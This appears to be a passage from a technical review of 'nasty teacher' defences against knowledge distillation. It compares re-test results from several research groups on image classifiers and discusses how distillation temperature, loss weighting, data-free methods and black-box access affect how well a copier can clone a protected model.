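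| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 63.07 | 67.35 ± 0.18 | 53.60 ± 0.04 | −9.47 | −14.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 57.01 | 64.99 ± 0.51 | 4.81 ± 0.19 | −52.20 | −49.90 |

On CIFAR-100, the two groups' accuracy losses agree closely, differing by less than a quarter of a point for the two pairs with a ResNet-18 student. MobileNetV2's accuracy collapsed again, to about 7% instead of 3%, and the deviations are small enough that both runs must have collapsed.

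On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost about a third less accuracy in Kundu and colleagues' experiments than in the original paper. They used half the original undermining weight on this dataset, which may explain the smaller loss. Their ResNet-18 baseline was also more than four points higher, so the two groups' training must have differed in other ways.

### The 2022 re-test

Jandial and colleagues worked from the original code but trained some students that Ma and colleagues had not tried on these datasets. They used a temperature of 20 for MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 and 4 for the plain CNN, and they report no repeated runs.

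| Dataset | Teacher → student | Labels alone | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Change | Original change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → plain CNN | 58.38 | 62.35 | 58.62 | +0.24 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | −65.75 | −65.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | −7.76 | −6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → plain CNN | 58.38 | 61.84 | 58.93 | +0.55 | – |
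| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.22 | 3.03 | −65.87 | −65.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 73.91 | 62.80 | −8.63 | −8.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 55.69 | 61.00 | 0.85 | −54.84 | −49.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 → ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30 | 63.45 | 23.78 | −36.52 | −32.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 55.89 | 57.84 | 1.10 | −54.79 | −50.31 |
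| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 → ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30 | 62.02 | 24.27 | −36.03 | −13.90 |

The plain CNN on CIFAR-100 ended 0.24 and 0.55 points above its baseline with the two nasty teachers, making it the exception to the claim by Ma and colleagues that no student can benefit from one. These gains are no larger than the sampling error, so they don't show that the CNN learned anything useful, but they make a loss of several points very unlikely. The nasty teachers removed most of the three or four points that a normal teacher would have added to the CNN's accuracy, but didn't otherwise lower it.

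A likely reason is that the owner trained these teachers to mislead at a temperature of 20, while the CNN copied them at 4. On CIFAR-10, where both temperatures were 4, the accuracy of the same kind of CNN fell from 86.31% to 82.27%, nearly the same loss as in the original.

Temperature may also explain an unusually large loss on CIFAR-10. A ShuffleNetV2 student that copied a teacher trained at temperature 4, using a temperature of 20 itself, fell from 91.03% to 79.73%. That loss of 11.3 points is well outside the original range of 1.7 to 4.3 points for the dataset (MobileNetV2's results there conflict from one group to another). The original range therefore depends on the choice of settings and students.

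The two groups' results differ most for ShuffleNetV2 with a nasty ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. The student reached 41.84% accuracy in the original and 24.27% in the re-test, with the same published values of ω, α and both temperatures. A gap of 17.6 points is too large to be sampling error. Perhaps this pair is close to the point where the student's accuracy collapses, so small differences in training have a large effect. This is a guess, since there are no repeated runs to check it against.

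### Later re-tests

Yilmaz and Keles included nasty teachers as a comparison for their adversarial sparse teacher. Their results with a nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and with a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, are as follows:

| Dataset | Teacher → student | Labels alone | Nasty teacher | Change | Original change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → plain CNN | 86.64 | 82.98 | −3.66 | −4.18 |
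| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNetC-20 | 92.37 | 88.54 | −3.83 | −4.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNetC-32 | 93.41 | 90.07 | −3.34 | −3.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 95.03 | 93.76 | −1.27 | −1.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10 | 67.14 | −4.96 | −8.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 78.28 | 73.87 | −4.41 | −5.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 77.55 | 75.99 | −1.56 | −3.09 |

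The CIFAR-10 changes in this table are recalculated from the accuracies because the published ones are misleading. Three of the published changes compare the student with one that learned from a normal teacher, although the paper describes them as drops from the baseline. The fourth, −6.62 for the plain CNN, matches neither comparison.

Every student lost accuracy again, and the losses on CIFAR-10 are close to the original ones. With the nasty ResNet-50, the losses are one to three points smaller than the original ones.

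Yang and Ye also report that students trained from nasty teachers with distillation methods that predate their own were less accurate than the label-smoothed baseline. Ye and colleagues, using other networks and settings, found much smaller accuracy losses, mostly under a percentage point.

### Does a bigger teacher do more harm?

In the original CIFAR-100 results, the ResNet-18 student lost 2.63 points of accuracy when trained on the outputs of a nasty ResNet-18, 5.50 with a nasty ResNet-50 and 8.92 with a nasty ResNeXt-29. ShuffleNetV2's losses rose in the same order. On Tiny-ImageNet the order was reversed for both students, with the nasty ResNet-18 doing the most harm and the nasty ResNeXt-29 the least.

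Re-tests give mixed results on whether a nasty ResNet-50 harms students more than a nasty ResNet-18. Kundu and colleagues confirm that it does for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, by a margin far larger than their deviations. On the same dataset, Yilmaz and Keles found that ShuffleNetV2 lost more accuracy to the nasty ResNet-18. Jandial and colleagues found that the two teachers harmed ShuffleNetV2 almost equally on Tiny-ImageNet.

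The inconsistency may arise because Ma and colleagues chose one undermining weight per dataset and used it for all three architectures, though the same weight may push one network much further from its reference than another. An owner can't assume that a better network will also be better protected. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt-29 lost the most accuracy of any nasty teacher and harmed the ResNet-18 student least.

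### Do more classes mean more harm?

Ma and colleagues tested only one pair, a ResNet-18 teacher with a ResNet-18 student, on all three datasets. The student lost 1.72 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2.63 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 14.00 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). But they also used a higher temperature for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, and doubled the undermining weight from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet, so the larger losses could come from these settings rather than the number of classes.

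Kundu and colleagues used the same weight and temperature for both datasets, but the student's accuracy loss still rose from 2.55 points on CIFAR-100 to 9.47 on Tiny-ImageNet. Something about the data must therefore matter. The number of classes could be the cause, but Tiny-ImageNet also has larger images and is harder for every network.

The pattern changes again when we compare error counts. The original ResNet-18 student made 35% more errors than its baseline on CIFAR-10, 12% more on CIFAR-100 and 34% more on Tiny-ImageNet. The increases on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet are nearly equal, and there is no steady trend with the number of classes. A cleaner test of whether the number of classes matters would use subsets of CIFAR-100 with, say, 10, 30 and 100 classes and keep all other settings fixed.

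### Gaps in the evidence

Only two groups report repeated runs. Kundu and colleagues used two seeds, which is barely enough to estimate a deviation, and Ye and colleagues averaged three runs. Kundu and colleagues also list each nasty teacher's accuracy without a deviation, so they probably repeated only the students. If so, nobody knows how much the harm to students varies between nasty teachers trained in the same way. It could vary a good deal, since a different random start may put the secondary peaks on different classes.

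None of these groups tested a nasty teacher on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Ye and colleagues ran experiments there only with their own defence and with a stingy ResNet-34. The stingy teacher barely affected students under ordinary distillation, with ResNet-18 ending 0.15 points below its label-smoothed baseline and MobileNetV2 0.10 points above. These students copied at temperature 1, so the result is a poor guide to how a nasty teacher would affect students at temperature 20.

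All the teachers and students in these experiments are convolutional networks that classify photographs. The results might not carry over to text, sound, or transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image classifiers. Transformers usually train with Adam or similar optimizers, which tend to limit step size, so if oversized steps cause MobileNetV2's collapse, a transformer student might lose only a few points of accuracy.

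The students also appear to have started from random weights. Someone copying a model for a real product would more likely start from a network pretrained on millions of other images, which might need far fewer passes over the nasty teacher's outputs. It is an open question whether such a student would lose less accuracy or would lose what it had learned in pretraining, and testing this on CIFAR-100 would take little compute.

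## How does the harm change with temperature, loss weighting and available data?

In the main experiments, the copier distils at the same temperature the owner used for nasty training, puts 90% of the loss weight on matching the teacher's outputs, and has every training image with its label. A real copier can choose a different temperature and weight, and may have far less data.

### The copier's temperature

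The owner must fix τ_A before releasing the teacher, but the copier picks τ_s afterwards and can try several values. Ye and colleagues point out that a copier could also use a different temperature for each class.

Ma and colleagues varied the temperature τ_s from 1 to 20 with ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report that the nasty teacher lowered students' accuracy at every temperature, even at 1, where the student copies the ordinary probabilities. The harm generally grew as the temperature rose.

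They explain the trend by saying that higher temperatures usually make the outputs noisier. "Noise" is a loose word for it, since the teacher still gives the same output every time it gets the same image. Softening raises the wrong peaks relative to the correct class. The teacher in the earlier worked example, with its single secondary peak, shows how much difference this makes:

| Copier's temperature | True class | Secondary peak |
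|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% |
| 20 | 53% | 47% |

A higher temperature makes the teacher's outputs a worse target for the student and also gives them more influence relative to the labels.

The trend probably doesn't continue far beyond a temperature of 20. At very high temperatures, the KL divergence multiplied by τ_s² approaches a squared difference between the two networks' logits, which no longer depends on the temperature, so the harm should level off. Jandial and colleagues rescued students at temperatures of 50 or more, but this doesn't contradict that expectation, because they multiplied the KL term by at most 50, whereas τ_s² would have been at least 2,500.

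Copiers have some reason to choose a high temperature. *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on watermarking, reports that copies distilled from watermarked classifiers generally became more accurate as the temperature rose, up to an optimum that varied with the task. It tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. A copier who raises the temperature in the hope of similar gains from a nasty teacher will move towards the settings that do the most harm.

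But a low temperature seems to do little harm when the teacher is normal. Kundu and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at temperatures from 2 to 20, and students of the normal teacher stayed above their baseline even at the low end. Ye and colleagues measured how much a normal ResNet-50's outputs vary among images of the same class, because they consider this variation the useful part of what a teacher transfers. For three CIFAR-100 classes, it was greatest at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4.

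A copier who suspects the teacher can therefore start with a low temperature without losing much. On CIFAR-100, where owners train their teachers at temperature 20, this may avoid most of the damage. When Jandial and colleagues distilled a plain CNN from such teachers at temperature 4, it ended slightly above its baseline, which is evidence against harm at every temperature.

### MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10

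Two groups distilled a nasty ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and got very different results. Both trained the teacher with ω = 0.04 and τ_A = 4, and both gave the term for matching the teacher's outputs 90% of the weight in the student's loss.

| | Kundu and colleagues | Jandial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student's temperature | 4 | 20 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Passes through the data | 180 | 160 |
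| Tenfold cuts in learning rate | After passes 120, 150 and 170 | After passes 80 and 120 |
| Nasty teacher's accuracy | 94.67% | 94.28% |
| Student, labels alone | 90.12% | 89.58% |
| Student of the normal teacher | 91.36% | 89.30% |
| Student of the nasty teacher | 88.13% | 31.73% |

The student lost 2 points in one experiment and 58 in the other. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because Jandial and colleagues' MobileNetV2 also collapsed with an early-stopped nasty teacher (28.58%) and with their own improved defence (22.12%), while Kundu and colleagues' MobileNetV2 reached 88.76% with a nasty ResNet-50.

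Temperature is the most likely cause because it is the largest difference in the table, and the sweep also supports this explanation. The learning rate could also have contributed, though the lower rate didn't prevent MobileNetV2's collapse on CIFAR-100. Repeating Jandial and colleagues' experiment with only the student's temperature changed to 4 would test this with little effort.

### The weight on the teacher

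Ma and colleagues also varied the distillation weight α from 0.1 to 1.0. The nasty ResNet-18 generally lowered students' accuracy throughout this range, though students did better when α was small. Kundu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 clearly improved as they reduced α from 0.9 to 0.2.

A copier can therefore reduce the harm by lowering α. Ma and colleagues argue that the student then also depends less on the teacher, and so gains less from distillation.

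This is certainly true at α = 0, where the student ignores the teacher and reaches its baseline. But that fallback limits the harm the owner can do. A copier who also trains a student on labels alone can keep the better of the two students, and so loses only the wasted computation and the gain a normal teacher would have provided. For a ResNet-18 copying a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100, that gain is 3.40 points.

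Between the extremes, the argument holds only if the benefit and the harm shrink together, and they may not. The outputs still contain something useful, so a copier might find settings that keep it while avoiding most of the harm.

Changing α alone is also a limited way to look for such settings, because the teacher's influence on the student depends on the temperature as well. At temperature 20, an α of 0.1 still gives the teacher a coefficient of 2 in the student's gradient, compared with 0.9 for the labels. The two coefficients are equal at an α of about 0.05, which is below the range of either sweep. At temperature 4, they are equal at an α of 0.2. Searching over α and temperature together would test the argument more fairly.

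Ye and colleagues' results show that the harm can be small under other conditions. They applied ordinary distillation to nasty teachers in six pairings of teacher and student, four on CIFAR-100 and two on Tiny-ImageNet. The students' accuracy ranged from 1.04 points below the label-smoothed baseline to 0.07 points above it. The largest drop was for a ShuffleNetV2 student with a nasty ResNet-50 teacher on Tiny-ImageNet, but that student still reached 59.57%, far higher than in the same pairing in the original experiments or in Jandial and colleagues'. Weaker nasty training may explain part of the difference.

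### Copying without labels

A copier may have suitable images but no labels. The student then has to learn from the teacher alone, which means setting α to 1. Jandial and colleagues tried this with the training images of two datasets.

At the usual α of 0.9, which gives the labels a tenth of the weight, the labels did almost nothing to protect the plain CNN and ShuffleNetV2 students. On CIFAR-10, the plain CNN reached 82.27% with labels and 82.64% without them. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 reached 63.67% with labels and a nasty ResNet-18 teacher, and 62.80% with labels and a nasty ResNet-50 teacher, compared with 64.41% without labels.

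Whether the defence succeeds in this case depends on what the CNN is compared with. Its accuracy is 3.67 points below its baseline of 86.31%, but a copier without labels could not have reached that baseline. Starting with unlabelled photographs, the copier has obtained a classifier that is 82.64% accurate.

A copier could probably do better by ignoring the probabilities and using the teacher's top class for each image as its label. Nasty training rewards correct predictions on the training images, so nearly all of these labels should be right, and the student should come close to its baseline. With new images of the same kind, about 5% of the labels would be wrong on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100. A defence that preserves the teacher's accuracy can do little about this, and can only remove the extra benefit a copier would get from the wrong-class probabilities.

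### Copying with fewer images

Ma and colleagues varied the share of training images available to the student from 10% (500 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100) to 90%. They report that nasty teachers consistently harmed the student compared with normal teachers.

A copier with little data would want to know whether using the nasty teacher is worse than training on labels alone. Comparing nasty teachers with normal ones doesn't answer this, because training on labels alone also gets much less accurate with a tenth of the images. A nasty teacher's student could be much less accurate than a normal teacher's student and still be more accurate than one trained on the same images without a teacher.

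The length of training may also matter. Ma and colleagues kept their other settings the same. If those settings include the number of passes through the data, a student with a tenth of the images also took a tenth as many training steps. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, instead made more passes through smaller datasets to keep the number of steps constant.

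Results from Jandial and colleagues suggest that scarce data makes a student more vulnerable. They compared ordinary distillation with their high-temperature method, using the same nasty teacher and the same share of the images. The gap was widest at the smallest share, 10%, where ordinary distillation was about 15 points behind, so the teacher's outputs could evidently support a much better student than ordinary distillation produced.

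### Making images from a trained network

A copier with no images has to find substitutes. Random noise doesn't work well. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a student trained on a CIFAR-10 teacher's responses to noise reached only 14.89% accuracy. The paper's method, DAFL, instead trains a generator network to turn random numbers into images that the teacher responds to as it does to its own training data.

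The generator's loss has three parts. Let p be the teacher's probabilities for a generated image, t its top class for that image, and f the features just before its last layer. With $\bar p$ for the average of p over a batch and H for entropy, the loss, averaged over the batch, is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,t) - a\,\lVert f\rVert_1 - b\,H(\bar p)$$

where a and b are fixed weights. The first term rewards images that the teacher classifies confidently, as it does real ones. The second rewards strong features, on the assumption that real images excite the network more than random ones do. The third rewards a balanced mix of classes, since otherwise the generator could produce the same few classes over and over. A student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on the generated images.

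With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, DAFL reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100. The same student trained on the real images and labels reached 93.92% and 76.53%, so the lack of data lowered accuracy by only about two points.

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dreaming to Distill*, has no generator. It starts with an image of random noise, chooses a class, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the teacher assigns the image to that class. That alone produces poor images, so the method adds a penalty for unnatural-looking pixels and another for unnatural activity inside the network:

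$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l - \hat\mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the activations in layer l for the synthetic images. $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the averages from training, which many convolutional networks store in their batch normalisation layers (which keep activations on a standard scale). Matching these statistics makes the synthetic images resemble the training images at every level of the network. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-34 teacher reached 29.98% accuracy without this penalty and 91.43% with it.

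### Nasty teachers without training data

Ma and colleagues used DAFL to distil normal and nasty ResNet-34s into ResNet-18s.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | DAFL student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 95.42 | 92.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nasty | 94.54 | 86.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 76.97 | 71.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nasty | 76.12 | 65.67 |

Nasty training lowered the student's accuracy by 6.34 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.39 on CIFAR-100, increasing its errors by 84% and 19%, respectively. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable because the normal teacher's student came within 0.3 points of Chen and colleagues' original result. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.41 points lower, so differences in how the two groups ran DAFL could account for several points.

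These drops are relative to the student of a normal teacher. A copier with no images has no such baseline and still ended up with a classifier that is 86% accurate, so the nasty teacher made data-free copying less effective but didn't stop it. Ma and colleagues argue that a loss of more than 5% is unacceptable in applications such as autonomous driving. That may be true, but anyone with such strict requirements would probably also reject the normal teacher's student, which is 92.49% accurate.

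Jandial and colleagues also applied DAFL to a nasty teacher on CIFAR-10. ShuffleNetV2 reached 70.04% accuracy, MobileNetV2 41.79% and the plain CNN 16.38%. There are no matching results for a normal teacher, so it is unclear how much the defence lowered these accuracies. Some of these students may simply learn badly from synthetic images.

Ma and colleagues tested DeepInversion by comparing the images it generated instead of training students. Those from a normal ResNet-34 looked realistic, while those from a nasty one contained distorted noise and features of the wrong categories. They conclude that nasty teachers prevent illegal reconstruction of training data.

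This is encouraging for privacy, although a few example images can't rule out that a better method would recover more. The appearance of the images doesn't reliably show how useful they are for copying a model. Micaelli and Storkey trained a student on generated images that mostly looked like meaningless high-frequency patterns, and it still reached 83.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues likewise call DAFL's images unrecognisable, although students trained on them exceed 92% accuracy.

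The distortion may occur because a nasty teacher gives real photographs a secondary peak. A normal teacher is nearly certain about most real photographs, so a search for images that it classifies confidently can end at something realistic. With a nasty teacher, the search may have to move away from realistic images to get rid of the secondary peak. If so, DAFL would suffer in the same way, and its students would do worse partly because the images are bad, not only because the outputs are misleading. One could separate the two causes by generating images with the nasty teacher and labelling them with the normal one, then doing the reverse.

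### Do these methods work on a black box?

In the data-free experiments, the student uses only the teacher's probabilities in the last step, when it learns to match the outputs. The earlier steps, which produce the images, use more than those probabilities, although Ma and colleagues say that the students have access to nothing else.

DAFL trains its generator by back-propagation through the teacher, which means calculating how each weight and activation along the way affects the loss. It also uses the teacher's features. In a test on handwritten digits, leaving out the feature term lowered the student's accuracy only from 98.20% to 97.25%, but the other two terms still need gradients through the teacher. DeepInversion also needs those gradients, along with the stored means and variances. In their introduction, Ma and colleagues describe data-free distillation as recovering training data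 from a network's weights.

Some of the confusion may come from Chen and colleagues, who present DAFL as suitable for networks whose architecture and parameters are unknown, although their algorithm doesn't fit that description.

This matters because a customer of an online service has neither gradients nor internal statistics. Someone who has them normally has the whole network and can run it without training a student. The results are still relevant if that person wants a smaller version, or one that is harder to trace to the owner, but they don't show how well a nasty teacher resists a customer who can only submit images and read the answers.

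Kundu and colleagues tried to separate these cases with the zero-shot method of Micaelli and Storkey. It trains a generator to make images on which student and teacher disagree, and trains the student to agree with the teacher on them. An optional attention term also trains the student to match maps of where in the image the teacher's internal layers respond most strongly. Kundu and colleagues call the method grey-box with this term and black-box without it. The student is always an ordinary ResNet-18, and the task is CIFAR-10.

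| Teacher | Attention term | Student of normal teacher (%) | Student of nasty teacher (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 93.41 ± 0.21 | 87.70 ± 1.20 | −5.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 90.54 ± 1.16 | 80.34 ± 1.19 | −10.20 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 22.08 ± 0.56 | 20.95 ± 0.91 | −1.13 |

With the attention term, nasty training did substantial harm, and the drop in accuracy with ResNet-34 is close to what Ma and colleagues found with DAFL. Without the term, the nasty teacher's student reached only about 21%, but the normal teacher's student did hardly any better, so nasty training doesn't explain the low accuracy.

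The method itself seems to have failed with this pair of networks. With other architectures, Micaelli and Storkey lost only about two points of accuracy on average when they dropped the attention term. Without that term, the student that Kundu and colleagues gave an extra output partway through the network reached 80.71% accuracy when trained from the normal ResNet-50 and 79.93% from the nasty one. The teacher's outputs were therefore enough to train a fairly good student, and nasty training lowered the student's accuracy by less than a point.

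Even this version isn't strictly black-box. The generator learns to increase the disagreement between the two networks, which, as Micaelli and Storkey describe the algorithm, requires gradients through both the teacher and the student.

Copiers who can see only outputs do have other options. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) presents a data-free method that uses the teacher only to obtain logits. It is a "zeroth-order" method, meaning it estimates gradients by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so estimating the effect of each one separately would take thousands of queries per step, although methods that change many pixels at once need fewer. An owner who charges for queries or limits their number would therefore have some protection whether or not the teacher was nasty.

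A simpler option is to use other photographs. Chen and colleagues trained a student on a normal CIFAR-10 teacher's responses to CIFAR-100 images, and it reached 90.65% accuracy, 1.57 points less than with DAFL. This method needs no gradients or internal statistics from the teacher, and none of its training images. Repeating the experiment with a nasty teacher would match a paying customer's situation much more closely than the DAFL and DeepInversion experiments do.

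## Does nasty training make a classifier undistillable?

That depends on what the copier's student has to beat. Researchers have judged nasty teachers by three standards:

| Standard | The defence succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Normal teacher | the student does worse than it would with a normal teacher |
| Student baseline | the student does worse than it would on the true labels alone |
| Label-smoothed baseline | no distillation method gets the student above the accuracy it would reach on smoothed labels |

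Jandial and colleagues use two of these at once. They call a method a defence if students do worse with it than with the undefended teacher, and they say that stealing has happened if the student beats its own baseline. Their plain CNN on CIFAR-100 gained 0.24 points over its baseline from a nasty ResNet-18, far less than from a normal one, so the defence worked but the stealing also narrowly succeeded.

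The label-smoothed standard comes from Yang and Ye, who call a network distillable if some method produces a student that beats the label-smoothed baseline, and "KD-resistant" to a particular method if that method can't. Failed attempts can't prove that a network is undistillable, because an untried method might succeed. Ma and colleagues' main experiments used only ordinary distillation, so they could show at most that a network resists that method.

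Ye and colleagues give two reasons for using smoothed labels as the baseline. First, a copier who can't do better than smoothed labels has no reason to use the teacher. Second, at a high enough temperature, any teacher gives all classes nearly the same probability, and mixing that with the true label produces a smoothed label. A copier who softens only the teacher's outputs can therefore roughly match this baseline with any teacher, nasty or not.

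### What can the defence deny a copier who has labels?

Ma and colleagues argue that even a company with the same training data can't clone a nasty teacher, because copying it would make the company's student worse. But such a company can train its student on the labels alone, so it loses only the improvement a normal teacher would have provided. Across the 26 pairings in the main tables, that improvement was 2.4 points at the median and 4.27 at most.

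Label smoothing further reduces the gain that a nasty teacher can deny a copier. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, smoothing the labels raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.05% to 78.76% without any teacher. That gain of 2.71 points is larger than the 2.21 points that the same student gained from a normal ResNet-50 in the original experiments. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a competent copier with labels may have very little left to gain from copying a teacher.

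### The top label can still be copied

A copier without labels can't use either baseline, but it can still train on the nasty teacher's top classes as labels. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* makes this objection to defences that distort a classifier's probabilities but preserve its top prediction, and presents an attack that needs only that prediction.

The usual reply is that the owner has still kept something back, because top labels carry less information than full probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured how much that extra information helps a copier. The copiers had the training images without labels, and the teachers were normal. On CIFAR-100, a small residual network reached 47.0% accuracy from the teacher's top labels and 47.3% from its full probabilities. On CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% from top labels and 81.4% from full probabilities.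 The full probabilities made little difference because the teachers were so confident. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the nine wrong classes together received less than one millionth of the probability.

Softening the outputs to temperature 4 before training the student on them had a larger effect. It raised the student's accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered it by 1.0 on CIFAR-10. These were weak students, trained for only 50 passes on unaltered images, and better ones might gain different amounts. The reply seems to be right for some datasets and wrong for others, and where it is right, the information adds only a few points of accuracy.

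An owner can also withhold that information by returning only the top class, which doesn't reduce accuracy or require special training. Jandial and colleagues object to a similar idea, releasing only the few highest scores, because many applications need all the scores. The objection is fair, but nasty training distorts the probabilities, and it is useful mainly to owners whose customers need them.

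### The 2025 re-test

Ye and colleagues tested nasty teachers against seven distillation methods. Three were designed for use with a cooperative teacher, and four for copying a network against its owner's wishes. The teachers were VGG16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each result is the average of three runs.

For each nasty teacher, they tried three undermining weights and kept the largest that lowered accuracy by no more than about half a point. The chosen weights were 0.01 for ResNet-50 and 0.005 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, and 0.001 for both networks on Tiny-ImageNet. The nasty and normal VGG16 were both 73.75% accurate.

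The students trained for 200 passes by stochastic gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 that fell tenfold after passes 60, 120 and 160. Ordinary distillation used a temperature of 4 and a distillation weight α of 0.9. For the label-smoothed baseline, Ye and colleagues tried 13 amounts of smoothing, from 0.01 to 0.9. They describe picking an amount that made the baseline beat every copier's student, but it can only have done so for students that copied models trained with their own defence. This choice makes the baseline harder to beat, so it doesn't favour the students that copied nasty teachers.

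| Dataset | Nasty teacher → student | Label-smoothed baseline | Ordinary distillation | Best of seven methods | Best minus baseline | Worst of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 → VGG11 | 71.94 ± 0.09 | 71.40 ± 0.34 | 73.44 ± 0.16 | +1.50 | 63.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 → ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 ± 0.18 | 72.44 ± 0.43 | 72.83 ± 0.20 | +0.18 | 6.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → VGG11 | 71.94 ± 0.09 | 72.01 ± 0.25 | 72.03 ± 0.19 | +0.09 | 62.94 |
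| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 78.76 ± 0.08 | 78.41 ± 0.25 | 79.26 ± 0.29 | +0.50 | 68.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 63.56 ± 0.06 | 63.27 ± 0.14 | 64.67 ± 0.16 | +1.11 | 53.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 → ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 ± 0.15 | 59.57 ± 0.22 | 61.55 ± 0.12 | +0.94 | 31.55 |

Ordinary distillation beat the baseline in only one of the six pairs, but the best method beat it in all six. All four nasty teachers were therefore distillable by Yang and Ye's definition.

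Two of those six wins are doubtful. If all seven methods were equal to the baseline and single runs varied by 0.2 points, an average of three runs would vary by about 0.12, and the best of the seven averages would be about 0.16 above the baseline by luck. The margin of 0.09 is smaller than that, and the margin of 0.18 is barely larger. The other four wins, from 0.50 to 1.50 points, are probably real.

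The choice of method matters much more than these margins, since two of the seven methods made ShuffleNetV2 collapse when it copied the nasty VGG16. In two of the six pairs, the best method was designed for cooperative teachers, so the copier didn't always need a special attack.

Whether a nasty teacher counts as undistillable can depend on the baseline. ResNet-18 trained by ordinary distillation from the nasty ResNet-50 scored 0.35 points below the label-smoothed baseline, so by that measure the teacher resisted ordinary distillation. But the student scored 2.36 points above the 76.05% that ResNet-18 reached on plain labels. The original experiments used that plain-label baseline, and by their standard the distillation clearly succeeded.

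The same pair lost 5.50 points in the original, where the student copied at temperature 20 instead of 4. The strength of the nasty training may also have differed. On Tiny-ImageNet, Ye and colleagues' undermining weight was a tenth of the original one, and their formula leaves out the temperature, so even the same weight might not make the training equally strong. The re-test also doesn't include the more harmful teacher that an owner could have made by accepting a two-point loss of accuracy. It is therefore good evidence against nasty teachers that lose almost no accuracy, but weaker evidence against the ones in the original tables.

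The re-test also has no results for students of a normal teacher, so we can't tell how much the nasty training reduced students' accuracy. The closest thing to a control is a set of teachers trained with label smoothing, which isn't meant as a defence but is known to make teachers less useful to students. Nasty training gave no better protection than label smoothing against the best of the seven methods. Over the same six pairs, students of the nasty teachers were on average 0.3 points more accurate than students of the label-smoothed teachers.

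Yang and Ye call nasty teachers "fully distillable". In experiments by several groups, students adapted to nasty teachers recover most or all of the accuracy that ordinary distillation loses.

Ye and colleagues call their defence "undistillable" because the best copies ended between 0.03 and about 0.3 points below the baseline. I would be wary of reading too much into the word when the margins are this small. In the closest CIFAR-100 case that they rechecked, the copy was below the baseline with each of five random seeds, so the difference may well be real. But being 0.1 points above or below the baseline would hardly matter to someone copying the model.

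### Why nasty outputs still carry information

Ye and colleagues explain their results by how much a teacher's outputs vary among images of the same class. If a teacher gave every image in a class the same output, for example every dog photograph, a student would learn from one fixed target per class. This is close to training on smoothed labels, whichever distillation method the copier used. A student can learn more than this from the teacher only if the teacher's outputs also vary within a class.

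Conditional mutual information measures that dependence. It is the spread described earlier, averaged over the classes.

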